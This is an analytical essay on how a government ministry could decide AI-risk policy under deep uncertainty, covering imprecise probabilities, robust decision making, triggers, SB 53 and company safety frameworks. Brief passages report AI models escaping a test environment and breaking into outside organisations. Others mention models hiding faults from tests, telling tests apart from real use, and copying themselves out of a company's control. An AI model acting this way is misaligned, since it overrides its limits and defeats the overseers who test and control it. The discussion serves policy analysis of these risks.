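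### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities, because there is no good rule for acting on them. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on whether it will rain tomorrow. The person knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing new about the weather between them.

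- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. But suppose the person's probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected value then runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and bet B's runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Many rules for imprecise probabilities allow people to refuse a bet whose expected value might be negative. Someone who follows such a rule can refuse both bets and give up a guaranteed $5.

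Elga considers ways to prevent this. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. They would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is odd for someone who thinks the evidence is too vague to support an exact number. They could instead plan to take bet B whenever they refuse bet A. But Elga points out that taking bet B has the same consequences whether or not anybody offered bet A first, and he sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to treat the two cases differently.

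The best reply to Elga's argument uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and requires the person to think ahead. If they refuse bet A, they will also refuse bet B, because its worst expected value is a loss of $7.50, and they will end up with nothing. If they take bet A, they will then take bet B, because a certain $5 is better than a bet that might have an expected loss of $5. They can see this in advance, so they take both bets. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes his argument, but adds that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

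Ellsberg's urns show how this can happen. Suppose a $40 ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from urn B matches a colour, black or red, picked by a fair coin toss. Before anyone sees the coin, the chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains, so the ticket is worth $50 and buying it brings an expected gain of $10. Once the buyer knows the colour is black, the chance of winning could be as low as 30%, and they will refuse the ticket. The same happens if the colour is red. Someone who foresees this would pay up to $10 not to learn the colour before deciding.

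That result is strange, and serious for a ministry that might spend billions of dollars testing AI systems. The ministry could avoid the problem by deciding in advance how to respond to each test result and keeping to that plan, although Elga would ask why it should keep to a plan that no longer looks best. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

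Elga's bets still show why a ministry should judge its policies as a package. One research programme might pay off only if AI is easy to control and another only if it is hard. A ministry that considered each separately might reject both as too uncertain, even if together they were certain to be worth the money.

Elga's conclusion wouldn't help the ministry much even if it were right. He claims only that each rational person has a single probability, not that the evidence always picks out one correct number. An official with a q of 1.3% and another with a q of 14.5% could both meet his requirement, and they would still disagree about whether to prepare.

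### Testing a policy against many futures

All these rules take the list of policies as fixed, but another approach is to look for a better policy. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that governments ask how to choose actions today that fit their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Their method, robust decision making, came out of work at RAND in the 1990s on problems such as climate change and the move of eastern European countries to market economies.

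Analysts first agree with decision makers on the goals, the available policies and the things nobody knows. They then use a computer to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without deciding which combination is most likely. Next they search the results for conditions common to the failures. For example, a policy might fail mainly when AI capabilities double within a year and governments take more than six months to respond. Finally, people revise the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again. Lempert and Popper describe the computer's role as finding weaknesses in the strategies people propose.

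The revision often adds a trigger, an agreed sign that will set off a further measure. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) give the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive rules, which regulators update as they learn, as the default for new technologies. Information about these technologies is poor at first, and people may react to regulation in ways that change its effects.

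In the ministry's table, preparation fails when the risk is high. The ministry could add a trigger by preparing now and restricting AI development only if tests reveal a particular warning sign. Suppose that if the risk is high, the warning comes in time 80% of the time, and if the risk is low, there is a false alarm 10% of the time. Restricting after a warning costs the same as restricting now, on top of the 2 for preparation. The average costs are

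low risk: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4.0

high risk: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 60 = 21.6

With these averages, the policy's largest regret falls to 11.6, compared with 20 for immediate restriction. The policy also has the lowest expected cost of the four for any q between about 5% and 58%, so people who disagree widely about the risk could agree on it. A strict minimax rule would still select restriction, because a late warning would cost 60.

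The result depends on how often the warning comes in time. If it did so in only 20% of cases, the average cost at high risk would be 50.4, and immediate restriction would have less regret. The warning must come in time in more than 62.5% of cases for the trigger to have less regret than immediate restriction. The chance that the warning comes in time is also a probability, but the ministry can learn something about it by planting known faults in AI systems and counting how many the testers find. A system that deliberately hides its faults could make the tests look better than they are. The ministry can't run a similar test for the chance of extinction by 2100.

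The project proposal *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* raises the same difficulty. When companies or governments have reasons to keep information secret, a warning sign may become visible only when it is time to act, leaving almost no time to prepare. The proposal recommends using these computer methods in AI governance, where its author had not seen them used.

However, RAND has used them to study AI's economic effects. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The model distinguishes "horizontal" automation, in which machines take over people's work, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that are already automated. The scenarios varied how quickly automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how much different tasks depend on one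 another. Sytsma judged each combination by growth in income and inequality, by regret, and by how often it achieved a given goal.

All of the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever goal Sytsma chose. Whether to also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without government help. Many policies could achieve moderate growth, but very fast growth required increasingly specific technology and policy choices.

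This kind of result is useful because a government could adopt the incentives for vertical automation now and then track the two conditions that matter for the rest. But all the simulated futures came from one economic model, and a policy that does well in thousands of versions of a model can still fail if the model leaves out something important. The study also didn't examine catastrophes.

Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds can also mislead, because the result depends on how many futures of each kind the analyst simulates. If 9,000 have low risk and 1,000 have high risk, doing nothing is the best policy in 90% of them. If the numbers are reversed, it is the best in only 10%. Reporting a policy's share of successes therefore gives weights to the futures, even if the analyst only chose how many of each kind to simulate. The search for conditions that cause failure depends much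 less on those weights, so it is the more valuable part of the method when nobody trusts the probabilities.

### Who will act on a trigger

Even a reliable warning helps only if somebody responds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies robust decision making to AI companies' safety policies, though without running simulations. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain triggers, such as capability levels that require stronger safeguards. Mengesha finds that these triggers are mostly internal to each company and divided by type of hazard. They don't cover cases such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further.

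Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in specified scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between their plans. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. Participants wouldn't need to agree on how likely any scenario is, which is an advantage when forecasts differ as much as they do for AI.

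The bonds matter because companies can go back on their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Governments may be no more reliable. At a workshop on AI and jobs described in Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future*, some groups proposed triggers that would automatically expand measures such as unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. If the ministry doubts that it would really restrict AI development after a warning, it should lower the 80% in the calculation.

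False alarms are a danger too. Mengesha notes that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. A ministry that restricts AI development twice because of false alarms may have no support for a third restriction.

### When the sign of an effect is unknown

The table is based on the assumption that preparation reduces the harm. But testing might make AI systems easier to sell, which could bring in money and speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Suppose the chance of high risk is 15% if the ministry does nothing, so that doing nothing has an expected cost of 15. If preparation raised that chance to 18%, its expected cost would be 2 + 58 × 0.18 = 12.4, and it would still be worthwhile. If preparation raised the chance to 25%, its expected cost would be 16.5, which is worse than doing nothing. The two policies have the same expected cost if preparation raises the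 chance to about 22%.

If the ministry can say only that the chance after preparing would be between 10% and 30%, the expected cost of preparation is between 7.8 and 19.4. Neither policy is better across the whole range. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the ministry would now do nothing, only because it is less sure about the effects of preparation.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Helping someone across a road is a simple case. It might change who meets whom and, eventually, who is born, but we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant from helping than from not helping, so we can ignore the possibility. In complex cases, we have real reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions but can't tell how to weigh them. The effect of safety testing on the speed of AI development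 is a complex case because there is a specific argument on each side.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) uses a permissive rule for imprecise probabilities, which allows any option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. If the long-run effects of our actions are enormous and impossible to predict, hardly any option will beat another across the whole range. Mogensen concludes that people who care about the very long term lack a convincing decision theory that both takes this uncertainty seriously and supports the usual rankings of good causes. Unawareness, meaning that some effects haven't occurred to anyone, widens the ranges further.

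One reply is to reject probability ranges. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Elga's paper of the same title, the poster says they aren't worried by the argument from unawareness because it relies on imprecise probabilities. Someone with a precise estimate can always rank two policies. But if changing the estimate from 22% to 23% would reverse the ranking, the estimate has settled the choice without making it any better supported.

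The ministry could also narrow the range by studying whether companies that submitted to outside testing went on to raise more money or release products sooner. Or it could change the policy, for example by testing only for dangerous abilities and not publishing results that would help companies sell their systems. This won't work for effects centuries away, but the ministry's aim is limited to this century.

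If neither policy is better across the whole range, Mogensen's rule permits both, so the ministry may choose preparation for another reason, such as that it would protect people from accidents next year. But the ministry can't claim to have shown that preparation makes the long-term future better.

### Measures said to help at any level of risk

In the table, flexible preparation costs 2 and achieves nothing if the risk is low, so doing nothing is better whenever q is below 4.8%. Flexible preparation is therefore not one of the measures that are supposedly worth having whatever the risk, which advisers who distrust the forecasts often recommend.

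A measure is worthwhile at every value of q only if its ordinary benefits cover its costs. Suppose that preparation also brings benefits worth 3 whether the risk is low or high, for example by preventing fraud and system failures. Its net cost is then −1 if the risk is low and 57 if it is high, so it is better than doing nothing at every q. But restriction is better than preparation when q is above about 31%. People who recommend such measures don't always make clear that a measure can be better than doing nothing at every q without being the best policy at every q.

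Better defences against AI failures are a good candidate, because people already need them. According to a 2026 RAND paper, companies and governments are quickly adopting AI agents whose behaviour is unpredictable. In a survey it cites, almost a quarter of companies that used AI were making at least moderate use of agents. A hospital that can keep working when its software fails will benefit even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

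Independent testing is another candidate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends transparency and outside assessment of risks, partly because they give governments better evidence for later decisions. An outside tester who finds that a medical system gives dangerous advice helps patients whatever the chance of extinction. But testing could also encourage people to trust systems too much, or help companies sell more capable ones, so its benefits are less certain than they appear if the risk of extinction is high.

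The value of some measures depends on the scenario. In the workshop on AI and jobs, participants from the United States generally prioritised training under both slow and fast AI progress, while participants from other countries were more likely to think it mattered mainly if progress was slow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) looks for labour policies that would work under three competing views of AI. It also identifies signs that policymakers should track to find out which view is right. Policymakers would need those signs if the policies that work under all three views proved too weak.

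There is little evidence about how well the proposed measures work against catastrophic risks. RAND surveyed 24 American experts because the effectiveness of legal and policy measures is still uncertain (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). It is therefore safest to claim that a measure helps whatever the level of risk when most of its benefit comes from preventing ordinary harm, which the ministry can measure. Such a measure may do very little against a catastrophe. If the risk is high, the preparation that pays for itself still leaves an average loss of 57, and the ministry would have to decide about restriction separately.

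## When funders and governments may act on a contested estimate

A ministry that restricts AI development has to defend the decision to the people who pay for it, such as companies that lose products and patients who wait longer for new medicines. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a probability like 3% isn't an adequate defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument has two premises and a conclusion:

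1. A government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. The existing probabilities of extinction from AI are beliefs of that kind, because forecasters can't justify them to a sceptic.
3. So governments shouldn't use these probabilities to justify restricting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument most strictly to policies whose burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. They ask for less justification when the stakes are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption. They also exempt companies and other private decision makers, and they accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores, where forecasters can build a track record.

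### Testing the premises

The first premise resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens should justify the use of political power with reasons that others could reasonably accept. But Rawls applied this mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice. If it covered all regulation, it would rule out much of it, since reasonable people also disagree about speed limits and pesticides.

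People exposed to a danger can also ask for reasons. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% can reasonably reject the belief that it is negligible, and may want to know why the government lets companies take that risk with other people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. That rule is sensible when an activity affects only the people who choose it, but governments routinely stop people from endangering others. If reasonable people can reject both the high and the low estimates, the first premise doesn't favour either side.

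Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and a policy can be helpful in the first case but not in the second.

The second premise is mostly right about the numbers. Carlsmith published his reasons for each of six steps, so readers can see what they would have to accept. But he and the superforecasters differed about fiftyfold on the last three steps, and a reasonable person could side with either. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasoning, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect numbers.

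However, a government can have good reasons for a rule even without an estimate of the probability of extinction. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations. An official could cite these events to defend security rules for testing AI. The argument's conclusion therefore applies only to policies that would be unjustified without the estimate. A worldwide halt to AI research is much closer to being such a policy than a security rule is.

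Governments have also relied on expert judgement to impose restrictions on people when there was little data. In 1996 British scientists identified variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease linked to eating infected beef. Three years later, the US Food and Drug Administration advised blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although nobody had yet found a case spread by blood. The rule excluded about 2% of donors, who accounted for most of the time that American donors had collectively spent in Britain. British doctors found the first probable case of transmission by transfusion in 2003, and the agency dropped the rule in 2022.

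The agency could compare possible cut-offs by how much exposure each would remove, without knowing how dangerous the exposure was. But the people it turned away lost very little, and it could reverse the rule. The example is a good precedent for the ministry's $1 billion programme, which would cost each of the country's 340 million people about $3, but a poor one for a $3 trillion restriction, which would cost about $8,800 per person on average and far more for anyone whose work depends on AI.

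### A forecaster's reply

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends using probabilities for unique events. She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she has a professional interest in people using forecasts.

One of her examples is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, when some commentators were still ruling it out. A government deciding whether to evacuate its embassy could have used those figures. But this is a single success, chosen afterwards, on a question that resolved within weeks. It supports using forecasts of unusual events in policy, though not forecasts for 2100.

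Hickman also thinks numbers help people explain what would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the sceptic to one in 1,000 and the worried person to 10.2%. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, and the worried person gives it 80%.

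The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, already makes the overall risk at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

This is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The mistake helps Hickman's case in one way, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". But it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that most people can't reason well with very small probabilities. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

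The two sides disagree less about what policymakers should take from forecasts. Hickman thinks much of the value is in identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of the estimates matters less. A government can watch for those events even if the probability is disputed.

### How much evidence should come first

A government that acts too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but if it waits for conclusive data, people may be hurt in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts, including people who disagree about AI regulation, contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

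In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before acting gives some risks more attention than others. Researchers can easily measure whether a chatbot insults people, but not how it will change a society. A danger that has never occurred leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those flights. AI companies also fund much of the research and choose what to disclose.

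Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation in the 1960s. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody has evidence about extinction from AI comparable to the evidence the tobacco industry was denying. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Their ozone layer example is closer, since scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. However, in all their cases the danger turned out to be real, and a fair test would also include false alarms.

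Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules can produce the missing evidence.

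Suppose companies have 20 serious AI incidents a year and disclose one in ten, so the ministry hears about two. It would also hear about two if companies had only four incidents and disclosed half of them. Without mandatory reporting, the ministry can't tell a more dangerous industry from a safer, more honest one, however long it waits.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI. That is plausible for registration, but an official assessment might also give people false confidence in an unsafe system, and a small developer could find 15 sets of documents burdensome.

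They also criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article should have disclosed, though those ties don't make its argument wrong.

In 2025 Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 other researchers proposed policies to produce evidence faster, and this time they listed many of their industry ties. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also recommend strengthening defences, such as cybersecurity, that are already inadequate without AI. These proposals overlap heavily with those of Casper and colleagues. The two groups' remaining disagreement is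 mostly about when the evidence is good enough to justify a costly restriction.

Bommasani and his co-authors also suggest agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about whether or when AI will be able to help someone build a biological weapon might still agree on what a company should do if a test shows that it can.

### One law and one company's framework

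California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The table shows its main triggers, as described in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on the model and set up a way for staff to report dangers |
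| It also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Publish and implement a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months |
| It discovers a critical safety incident | Tell the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An official can check all three triggers without knowing the probability of extinction, so officials whose estimates are as far apart as 0.12% and 20% can apply the law in the same way.

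Legislators still had to judge risk when they chose the triggers. Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a small company could build a dangerous one. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as perhaps the only practical option until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone has to decide how probable such harm must be to count as material.

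A trigger can also fail to cover the event it was meant for. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The hack was probably excluded because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Engadget reports that OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The company had opposed a broader California bill in 2024, so the break-ins may have changed its position more than years of debate about probabilities did.

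The ministry would also have to enforce its triggers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hasn't done so. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California implements its AI safety law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

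The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capabilities as triggers. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, where a model could open entirely new routes to severe harm, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

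One of the framework's criteria for tracking a danger is that the danger must be plausible. Deciding this means judging probability, though the framework doesn't require a numerical probability of catastrophe. Judging plausibility is much easier than choosing between 3% and 0.38%, but people could still use the criterion to leave out a danger they find hard to believe.

The decision to add safeguards also depends on how a company treats unclear test results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose 10 of 100 models could give such help. Tests identify four of them and give unclear results for the other six. Of the 90 safe models, tests clear 70 and give unclear results for 20. A company that adds safeguards only when a test shows danger would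 release six dangerous models without them. If it instead adds safeguards unless a test rules out danger, all 10 dangerous models would have them, but so would 20 safe models that don't need them.

A ministry can explain its choice between these rules by comparing the harm from the six models with the cost of safeguards for the 20. But the stricter rule works only if dangerous models fail the tests, and Bengio and colleagues say models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, but most of these commitments are voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

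### How a private funder uses estimates

The funder Open Philanthropy chose causes by how important they were, how much others neglected them and how much its money could help. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, explained why AI met these criteria. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10% with "moderate robustness", and at least 1% with "high robustness". By transformative AI he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because he gave both figures, readers who doubted the 10% could ask whether the work was still worthwhile at 1%.

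This estimate helped Open Philanthropy choose a field to fund but couldn't show which grants would reduce the risk. In another 2016 essay, on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky wrote that the organisation would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He also didn't expect to be able to justify every decision fully in writing. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The value of the grant depended on how much it would influence OpenAI, which no survey of extinction risk could have shown.

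Narayanan and Kapoor's exemption for private decision makers makes sense for most grants, because a funder that wastes money on a research project mainly harms itself and the projects it could have funded instead. It makes less sense for a grant that might speed up AI development, or for a company that releases a powerful model because its own staff think the risk is low. If the funder or company is wrong, people who never agreed to the risk will share the harm.

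A ministry could adopt part of the funder's approach for research. If it funds ten independent projects that each have a 90% chance of failing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It can defend the programme to taxpayers without promising that any particular project will work. Ten restrictions with the same odds would be much harder to defend, because people would also have to obey the nine that were probably useless.
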